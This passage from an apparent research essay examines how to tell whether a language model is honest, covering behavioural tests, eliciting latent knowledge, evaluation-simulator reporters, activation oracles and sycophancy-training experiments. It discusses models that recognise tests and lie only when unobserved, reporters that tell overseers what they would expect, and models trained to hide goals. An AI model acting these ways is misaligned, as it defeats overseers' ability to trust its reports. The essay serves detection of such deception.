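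This is the strongest support for the behavioural repair, but it rests on several assumptions. The environment has a finite number of states and fixed probabilities of moving between them, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The agent fully observes the current state and pursues the goals that the experimenter sets, with a bounded failure rate. The assumption about goals supplies the part of the triad that language models usually lack. If the valve model were pursuing a hidden goal of its own, its choices would not reveal its estimates in this way.

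The theorem also assumes complete observation, but the operator's valve has a hidden position that the model has to infer from readings. The operator wants to know what the model thinks about that valve tonight, while the theorem concerns general knowledge of how an environment behaves, such as how often an open valve drains the tank. An agent might reveal a highly accurate model of the plant without revealing what it thinks about this valve.

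### Honest whenever anyone checks

A model could tell the truth in every test and still be dishonest, if it can distinguish tests from real use and lies when it thinks nobody will check. This is the most serious objection to judging honesty by behaviour, and interpretability researchers often give it as the reason for examining a model's internals.

Models seem to detect some tests. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of the person most likely to have written a prompt, it very often answered AI safety or machine-learning researcher for MASK prompts, but rarely for prompts from real users.

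A defender of the behavioural account can reply that it defines belief by what the model would do in any situation, including when no one is watching, and not just by what it does in tests. A model that would lie when unwatched is already disposed to lie, and it is dishonest whenever it lies. The objection therefore doesn't refute the definition, but it shows that the definition can be very hard to apply.

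How well behaviour can show that a model is honest depends on the tests. Friedman and Duede recommend "severe" tests, the philosopher Deborah Mayo's term for tests that a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. Suppose a dishonest model answers honestly on the 95% of tests it recognizes and lies on the rest. It has a 0.95^20, or about 36%, chance of passing twenty independent tests in a row, so a perfect record is weak evidence of honesty. If the model recognized only half of the tests, its chance of passing all twenty would be about one in a million. An engineer therefore learns more by reducing the share of tests the model can recognize than by adding tests of the same kind.

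The engineer can reduce the chance that the model recognizes a test by replaying real logs from past shifts instead of inventing scenarios, or by auditing the model's ordinary answers after a technician has checked the valve. She can also vary how obvious the evaluation is and measure whether the model's conduct changes, an option Smith and colleagues mention. If the model reports open valves 99% of the time when the prompt mentions an audit and 80% of the time otherwise, she can establish that something is wrong without first settling what the model believes.

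None of these methods can test a model in a situation that can't be staged. A model might lie only when it could gain permanent control of the plant, and no test could convincingly offer it that. Friedman and Duede accept that conduct in one context may not carry over to another, and they see the slow, piecemeal progress that results as a virtue. It is less of a virtue if the first failure leaves no chance to correct it. Friedl and colleagues prove a related limit on training that relies only on behaviour.

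An engineer who defines belief by behaviour can still look inside the network. She could search for a state that distinguishes tests from real use, suppress it, and see whether the model's answers change. This requires a decomposition, or at least a direction to suppress, but she uses it only as a tool, because behaviour already defines what she is trying to detect. If two readouts disagree, the better one is whichever more accurately predicts the model's behaviour in situations she didn't use to build either.

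A puzzle remains about a model that has an internal state that looks exactly like disbelief in its own answers but would never act on it in any situation. A representationalist may call those answers dishonest, while an interpretationist would say the word doesn't describe anything in the model. The disagreement makes no practical difference to the operator, since by hypothesis the model will never do anything that a sincere one wouldn't.

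### Interpretability needs behaviour

Friedman and Duede argue that work on internals, in turn, depends on behaviour. They describe a common method in interpretability research. Researchers list the features of belief, such as the four standards proposed by Herrmann and Levinstein, look for an internal state that has them, and conclude that the state is a belief. In Friedman and Duede's view, this method is too insensitive to context to rule out rival explanations. Their main example is that the state could be acceptance rather than belief. Another is that a model's beliefs could be fragmented, with different contexts bringing out different ones, which a probe trained on one kind of text could miss.

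They follow a 2017 argument about neuroscience by Krakauer and colleagues, who said that nobody would discover flight by studying a single ostrich feather. Biologists had to observe that birds fly by flapping their wings before they could ask what feathers contribute. Krakauer and colleagues also describe fish that find their way by generating electric fields. Researchers had studied these fish by applying electrical signals to the whole body. When they watched the fish hunt, they realized that whole-body signals resemble communication from other fish, while signals from prey reach only a small area. After applying signals to a small area, they found a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed.

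Friedman and Duede propose systematically varying a language model's weights and standing instructions, its prompts, its available tools, and how much of the earlier conversation it can see. At the plant, an engineer might give the model control of the alarm as well as the refill, or wipe its record of the shift, before she asks about the valve again. If a probe's output fits the model's behaviour in one arrangement but not in the next, she has learned something about the probe that she would not have learned from more activation data from the first arrangement.

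They also argue that many practical questions don't require attributing beliefs to a model. Sui and colleagues found that the false statements language models make up tend to read more like stories than their accurate ones. A user could therefore decide to check an answer because it is unusually story-like, without any theory of what the model believes.

That works for reliability, but like an accuracy test it can't distinguish an honest mistake from a lie. Smith and colleagues consider measuring falsehoods without referring to mental states, which has the same limitation. They think this might be a promising practical approach, but concede that the result would not strictly be a deception detector.

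## Latent knowledge without a privileged decomposition

Behavioural tests help least where the operator can't check the answer. Suppose the drain valve is in a sealed chamber, and the model has worked out from pressures and flow rates that the valve is open. The operator wants to train the model to tell her. Researchers call this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, where "latent" means hidden from the person asking.

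### The vault and the reporter

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the problem with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. An AI controls the building's many sensors and actuators. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes in the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI then carries out the sequence whose predicted footage people would rate highest. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, while the predicted footage would still look perfect. Yet the predictor must have taken the tampering into account, because otherwise it couldn't have predicted what a tampered camera would show.

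To extract this knowledge, developers add a reporter, a second output module that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They can train it only on scenes that people can judge with confidence, such as ones where a weak AI ran the vault and any tampering was obvious. They hope it will also answer correctly about scenes that people can't judge with confidence.

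Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in training. They assume that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which, and that people reason with a different one. A direct translator computes the value of each human variable from the predictor's variables. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while people have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in the robber's pack". The translator searches the points for the diamond and reports the matching value. An evaluation simulator (their "human simulator") uses only the footage and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

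People judge every training scene correctly, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. If someone mislabeled a scene, the simulator would have a lower loss because it would reproduce the mistake. When a plan fools the camera, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe.

### What does the direct translator translate?

This description starts from a list of the predictor's variables. Christiano and colleagues stipulate the list to keep the test case simple, and they expect real predictors to be messier. A trained network doesn't come with such a list. If the direct translator had to look up particular belief vehicles, such as units for the diamond or the valve, the argument against unit-level criteria would apply to it too, because another acceptable decomposition might not contain those units.

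A predictor may have a definite belief about every fact without storing each one in a fixed place. The Alignment Research Center, which published the 2021 report, received 197 proposals in a contest for solutions. Some would have made the reporter read only a small, fixed set of activations for each question. The center's *ELK prize results* gives the counterexample of a predictor that keeps a list of claims in some internal language. Where it stores a given fact might depend on which other facts it detected first.

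A function of the whole state avoids both problems. Like a linear probe, it doesn't depend on how anyone divides the activation vector into units, so premise 2 of the argument no longer matters.

But the evaluation simulator is also a function of the whole state, and it ignores most of its input. So what makes one function the correct translation?

*Prizes for ELK proposals*, the contest announcement, assumes that the predictor's model and the human model both reflect some underlying reality, and that there is a way to map between them. For concrete questions, such as where the diamond is, the right function gives the answer that is true in reality whenever the state contains enough information to determine it, including in scenes that people can't judge.

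A function that meets that standard reports the diamond's location correctly, but it may not report what the model believes. Suppose the valve model's state still contains the raw readings of three sensors, which together imply that the valve is open, but the model never combined them and acts as if the valve were closed. A sufficiently complex function could combine them and return "open", which is correct about the valve but not about the model's belief. This is another reason to limit the complexity of acceptable maps.

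Christiano and colleagues looked for a structural property that would favour the direct translator even when both reporters fit the training data. Entrants to the contest suggested others. Each had a plausible rationale and a counterexample:

| Prefer reporters that | Why this might favour the translator | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| are simple | The simulator must contain a whole human model of the world, but the translator needs only the definitions of a few concepts | If the predictor's model is big enough, translating it is more complicated than imitating a person |
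| read only early steps of the predictor's computation | The simulator needs the predicted footage, which comes last | A robber may rig the camera first, then steal the diamond only if nobody will notice. What people will believe is settled before what will happen |
| work with few predictors | The simulator reads only footage, so it works with many predictors | A simulator could check for the expected predictor and return nonsense with any other |
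| change their answers gradually | As a robber's trick gets faster, a person's verdict flips abruptly at the speed where the camera misses it | A predictor might store facts as sentences, where adding "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning |

The counterexample to simplicity matters most here, because simplicity is one of the standards for an acceptable decomposition. When a model's picture of the world is much larger than ours, that standard may favour the reporter that tells us what we would have thought anyway. But the table doesn't show how often simplicity would mislead us in practice, because Christiano and colleagues consider worst cases and reject a method as soon as they can describe one situation in which it fails.

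### When the model's concepts are not ours

In the vault example, the predictor has a variable for each point in space, and "inside the vault" is an easy function of those variables. But the predictor's concepts might be much further from ours. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that thinks in atoms while people think in solid objects, or one that forecasts society from principles that never mention individual people. They worry most about messy mismatches, where the model's internal variables don't correspond to any concept people would recognize. In *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

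They compare the problem to being given the code for our universe by the aliens who simulate it. After years of study, people might find the part of the code that corresponds to tables and chairs, and the match might be obvious once they saw it. But to train a reporter, developers have to state what would make a match right, rather than just hope to recognize it.

Sometimes nothing in a model settles which translation of its internal state into English is correct. Suppose a model of a valve tracks pressure and flow at a thousand points and has no separate variable for whether the valve is open. The seal has corroded, so liquid leaks past although the handle is at "closed". One translation counts a valve as open if liquid gets through, and another counts it as open if someone has turned the handle. They agree on every valve in good repair but disagree about this one. English speakers might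 disagree too, so a reporter that gives either answer isn't hiding anything. Christiano and colleagues exclude such cases by counting a reporter as having failed only if the model understands the question, the answer is unambiguously wrong, and the model knows that it is wrong.

W. V. Quine raised a similar problem about people in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist arrives among speakers of an unknown language, with no interpreter. A rabbit runs past, someone says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But whenever a rabbit is in view, so are undetached rabbit parts and a brief stage in a rabbit's life. She could point twice and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that, but first she has to translate "same", and a different translation can make the answers fit a rival hypothesis. Quine concluded that two incompatible translation manuals could both fit everything the speakers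 are disposed to say. He thought no further fact, even about the speakers' nervous systems, would make one of them right. Noam Chomsky objected that this is only the usual gap between theory and evidence in every science.

The milder form of Quine's problem concerns what individual words refer to. Suppose every valve at the plant has exactly one tag. We could take "V-7" to name the tag instead of the valve, and "is open" to mean "is the tag of an open valve". The sentence "V-7 is open" would then be true in exactly the same circumstances as before. This kind of indeterminacy is harmless because a verdict on honesty depends on whether the model believes the whole sentence. The disagreement between dictionaries in case one was harmless for a similar reason, because the parts differed but what followed about the valve did not.

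The stronger form of Quine's thesis concerns whole sentences, and would threaten verdicts on honesty if it were true. But Quine thought translators could be fairly confident about sentences closely tied to what speakers can observe, and that indeterminacy grows as sentences become more theoretical. "The drain valve is open" is closely tied to observation, although nobody can observe the valve tonight.

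The evaluation simulator fits only the evidence from scenes that people can judge, so it isn't a rival manual in Quine's sense, which would have to fit all the possible evidence. Opening the vault would show that the simulator's answer was wrong. Developers can't open the vault often enough to train on the results, so they don't know which reporter they have, but there is still a fact about which one it is. In the case of the corroded valve, though, opening the chamber wouldn't decide between the two translations.

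### When a linear translation leaves no ambiguity

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) ask how an AI could learn what a person values from her feedback when she sometimes misjudges what the AI did. They state conditions under which a translation between two sets of concepts is enough to remove a particular ambiguity.

On their account, she judges behaviour by its features. For each possible course of events ξ, a vector λ(ξ) lists how strongly each feature is really present. For each thing o that she might observe, ε(o) lists how strongly she *believes* each feature is present. Someone who doesn't know her concepts builds a second model with different features, which has its own vectors, λ̂(ξ) and ε̂(o). A linear map Ψ translates the second model's features into hers if

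$$\Psi\hat\lambda(\xi) = \lambda(\xi) \quad\text{and}\quad \Psi\hat\varepsilon(o) = \varepsilon(o)$$

for every ξ and every o. The first equation translates the facts, and the second translates what she believes about them. When such a map exists, the second model covers hers, meaning that it can represent every set of values she might have and the feedback she would give.

Covering isn't enough to recover her values; the second model must also be complete. It is complete if every possible λ̂(ξ) is a weighted sum of the vectors ε̂(o) for the observations she has rated. Then only one way of valuing courses of events fits her feedback.

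Lang and Forré illustrate completeness with a person who rates computer code based on four features: security vulnerability, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. She sees four pieces of code as (0, 1, 0, 1), (0, 0, 1, 1), (0, 3, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 0, 1). The fourth piece has a vulnerability that she missed. Because the first entry is always zero, a system that learns from her ratings can't tell whether she minds vulnerabilities and might conclude that she likes them. If she also rates a piece that she sees as (1, 0, 0, 1), the ratings determine how much she values each feature. Her mistake about the fourth piece then does no harm, as long as the system knows how she saw it.

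The theorem assumes that a translation exists and concerns the person's values, not the AI's beliefs. But the same linear algebra applies to readouts. Suppose the engineer has checked the valve twice. The model's state was (1, 0, 1) when the valve was open and (0, 1, 1) when it was closed, and she wants a linear function that returns 1 for open and 0 for closed. Both of these weightings work:

| State | Weights (1, 0, 0) | Weights (0, −1, 1) |
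|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1), checked | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 1), checked | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 2), unchecked | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1), unchecked | 0 | 1 |

The third state is the sum of the two checked states, so every linear function that fits the checks gives it the same value. The fourth isn't a weighted sum of the checked states, so the checks don't determine its value. In general, if the right translation is linear and the checked states span all the states that can occur, the checks determine the translation. This condition still holds after any invertible linear change of coordinates, so no decomposition needs to be privileged.

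Both assumptions can fail, and the second is likely to fail where it matters. Christiano and colleagues describe an attack on the vault that exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows. If that attack puts the predictor into a state with a component that was never active in any scene people could judge, the checks don't determine how to read that component. The translation also might not be linear. Lang and Forré note that sparse autoencoders map linearly from a language model's activations to features that people can interpret, and tentatively propose building covering models from existing large models.

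### Honesty as the most probable value

Friedl and colleagues define honesty without mentioning any part of a network. They describe the world by a causal influence diagram, a graph of variables and their causes that also marks an agent's decisions and what it gains from them. The agent has its own version, which represents its beliefs. When someone asks about a variable Y, let P(y) be the probability that the agent's version gives to the value y, after taking account of everything the agent observes. The answer y is honest if

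$$P(y) = \max_{v} P(v),$$

where v ranges over all the values that Y could take. An honest agent therefore reports the value that it considers most probable.

In the main example, a weather-reporting agent receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and someone asks it whether the sun was shining. Nobody measured sunshine, so it is latent for the agent and its developers. But sunshine affects the measurements, so the agent can estimate it from them. If warm, dry readings make sunshine 70% probable in the agent's own model, "sunny" is the honest answer, even if it rained unnoticed between measurements.

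An answer can be honest on this definition even if the agent thinks it is probably false. If the agent gives the valve a 40% chance of being open, 35% of being closed and 25% of being stuck halfway, "open" is honest. The definition in *Truthful AI*, which requires a speaker to believe what it states, would probably not allow that. Friedl and colleagues say that they chose to read the question as "What is your best guess?" and that other readings would need other definitions.

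The definition applies in the same way whether the agent stores its causal model as a sentence, a map or a pattern spread over every weight. But it does require there to be a fact about what that causal model is. The two valve models described earlier behave identically because one is 80% confident that the valve is open, while the other is only 50% confident but gives more weight to what happens if it is. If both say "closed", the first is dishonest, but the second is honest because it considers "open" and "closed" equally probable, so either counts as a best guess. No behaviour distinguishes the two models, so an engineer would have to find their probabilities some other way.

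The definition also assumes that the agent's causal model has the same variables as the world's, and that questions refer to them unambiguously. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that this sets aside ontology mismatch, and ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that matches nothing in one's own model. The definition avoids dividing the network into parts by assuming that the agent and its developers divide the world in the same way. That may be harmless for a valve in good repair, but with the corroded one, the model might assign precise probabilities to every flow and pressure and still have two "most probable" answers to whether the valve is open, one for each translation.

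Honest agents can be wrong because they lack information or because their model of the world is inaccurate. Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with two football referees who both report their best guess. One relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, and repeats a mistake they make. The other has perfect linesmen but ignores them because he wrongly thinks they have taken bribes.

Their Theorem 4.1 rules out both problems. In suitable environments, if an agent's observations determine the answer and the agent is capable enough, its honest answers are exactly the true ones. The proof relies on an earlier theorem that an agent which performs nearly optimally under every change to its environment must have a nearly accurate causal model. As the agent's performance approaches the optimum, the probability it gives to false answers shrinks towards zero, and once that probability is below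 one half, the true answer is the most probable.

Under these conditions the engineer could judge honesty by opening the chamber, without examining the model. But she needs to know that the model's readings are enough to work out the valve's position, and that the model is capable of doing so in this plant. If either is in doubt, a false answer might be an honest mistake.

### What perfect feedback cannot guarantee

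Based on Theorem 4.1, one might train agents to be honest by rewarding true answers. Two further theorems describe how this can fail when the evaluator giving the reward doesn't see the truth directly.

Theorem 5.1 covers evaluators who make learnable mistakes during training, meaning that the agent's best guess about the truth sometimes differs from its best guess about the evaluator's verdict. Suppose the evaluator judges the valve's position from a panel lamp that is stuck at "closed" on 70% of nights and is otherwise correct. If the agent is 90% confident that the valve is open, the evaluator will judge it closed with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73, so "closed" is the answer most likely to earn the reward. According to the theorem, every agent that performs optimally in such training is an evaluation simulator and therefore dishonest. Unbiased errors are less harmful. If the lamp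 instead showed the wrong position on one night in ten, the evaluator would judge the valve open with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the honest answer would be the one most likely to earn the reward.

Theorem 5.2 concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. In training, the goals "say what is most probably true" and "say what the evaluator will judge correct" lead to the same answers, so an agent with either goal gets a perfect score. If the training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in the training situations, it may produce the evaluation simulator, which is the agent with the second goal.

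In the theorem, a robustly capable agent chooses optimally in every situation in a given set. A strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, its algorithm may output either of them. For example, a procedure that keeps training until the agent passes a capability threshold isn't indifferent between an agent that passes and one that doesn't. The theorem shows that perfect scores alone don't rule out a simulator, but not that training will produce one, or probably will. If a developer had good reason to think that her algorithm favours direct translators, her strategy wouldn't be indifferent and the theorem wouldn't apply. The structural preferences in the table of reporters were attempts to supply such a reason.

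Another attempt changes how developers present the feedback. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, gave a small language model one-digit addition problems, each with a user's answer, and trained it to judge whether the answer was right. They designed the reward to encourage flattery, and it was sometimes higher for accepting a wrong answer than for rejecting it. Each prompt described how easily the evaluator could be swayed. After training, they gave the model a description it had never seen, of an evaluator who couldn't be swayed at all.

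The model then accepted wrong answers 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. In six of nine training runs the model learned to follow the description, and in the other three it stayed as sycophantic as before. The runs differed only in their random seed, so this is a practical example of what Friedl and colleagues mean by a strategy that "may" produce either kind of agent. The experiment is small, and the experimenters knew every sum, so it doesn't show that the method would get a model to report something nobody can check.

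### Readers of the whole state

Behaviour during training can't guarantee honesty, so researchers have a reason to look inside the model. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) describes the aim as finding patterns in a model's activations that point to the truth even when its output is misleading, and linear probes are the usual tool. But researchers have to choose what to read and how, and the dependence on decompositions comes from that choice.

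Methods that read the whole state seem to avoid the need to choose a decomposition. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain language. Karvonen and colleagues proposed activation oracles as a general-purpose tool in 2025, and Friedl and colleagues list them among the methods that predict a language model's beliefs. The engineer could give an oracle the valve model's activations and ask, "Does this model think the drain valve is open?" She needs no dictionary and doesn't have to say which part of the state contains the answer.

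This avoids the argument against unit-level criteria. But an activation oracle is a reporter in the sense of the 2021 report, so it raises the same problem of which reporter training will produce. It learns from examples whose answers somebody knows. An oracle that reports the model's view of the valve fits those examples, but so may an oracle that infers from the activations what the operator saw and answers as she would. If two oracles trained on different examples disagree about tonight's valve, the engineer again has several acceptable readouts and no agreed answer.

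An oracle can also reason well itself, so it is more likely than a linear probe to draw conclusions that the valve model never drew. She can test for this by giving the same oracle the plant's logs as text, without the activations. If it answers just as well, the answers it gave from the activations are poor evidence of what the valve model believes.

An oracle's overall error rate could also mislead the evaluator. In an invented example, she tests two oracles on 1,000 nights when a technician checked the valve, and the panel lamp was right on 990 of them. One oracle, a simulator, always answers what someone watching the lamp would think, so it is right on 990 nights. The other reads the model's view, which is always correct, but misreads it 3% of the time, so it is right on about 970. Judging by overall error rate, she would choose the simulator. But on the ten nights when the lamp was wrong,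 the simulator is always wrong, while the other oracle is right on nearly all of them. A useful error rate for a reader of latent knowledge therefore covers only the cases where the evaluator's view differs from the truth.

Such cases are rare, but researchers can create some by training a model to have a hidden goal and deny it. The transformer probe did no better on Hollinsworth and colleagues' models of this kind than the model's own probability of admitting the falsehood, so reading more of the model's state revealed no more than asking it a well-chosen question.

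Christiano and colleagues considered another way to create such cases. One person operates the vault and tries to fool a second, and the operator supplies the labels because she knows what she did. At the plant, a technician could open the valve and rig the lamp, and the engineer could then ask the oracle where the valve is. This test would catch an oracle that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates the most careful observer possible, who checks for every trick a technician could think of. That oracle would still be wrong about a trick that no person could think of. Giving the technician AI assistance widens the range of tricks the test covers, but only as far as the assistants can explain what they know.

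If developers use the oracle's verdicts as a training signal, the oracle takes over the evaluator's role, and a version of Theorem 5.2 seems to apply. A model whose internal states merely satisfy the oracle would score as well as an honest one wherever the oracle is right in training. This extension is informal because the theorem concerns feedback on answers, not activations, but it is a reason to reserve at least one reader for checking and keep it out of training.
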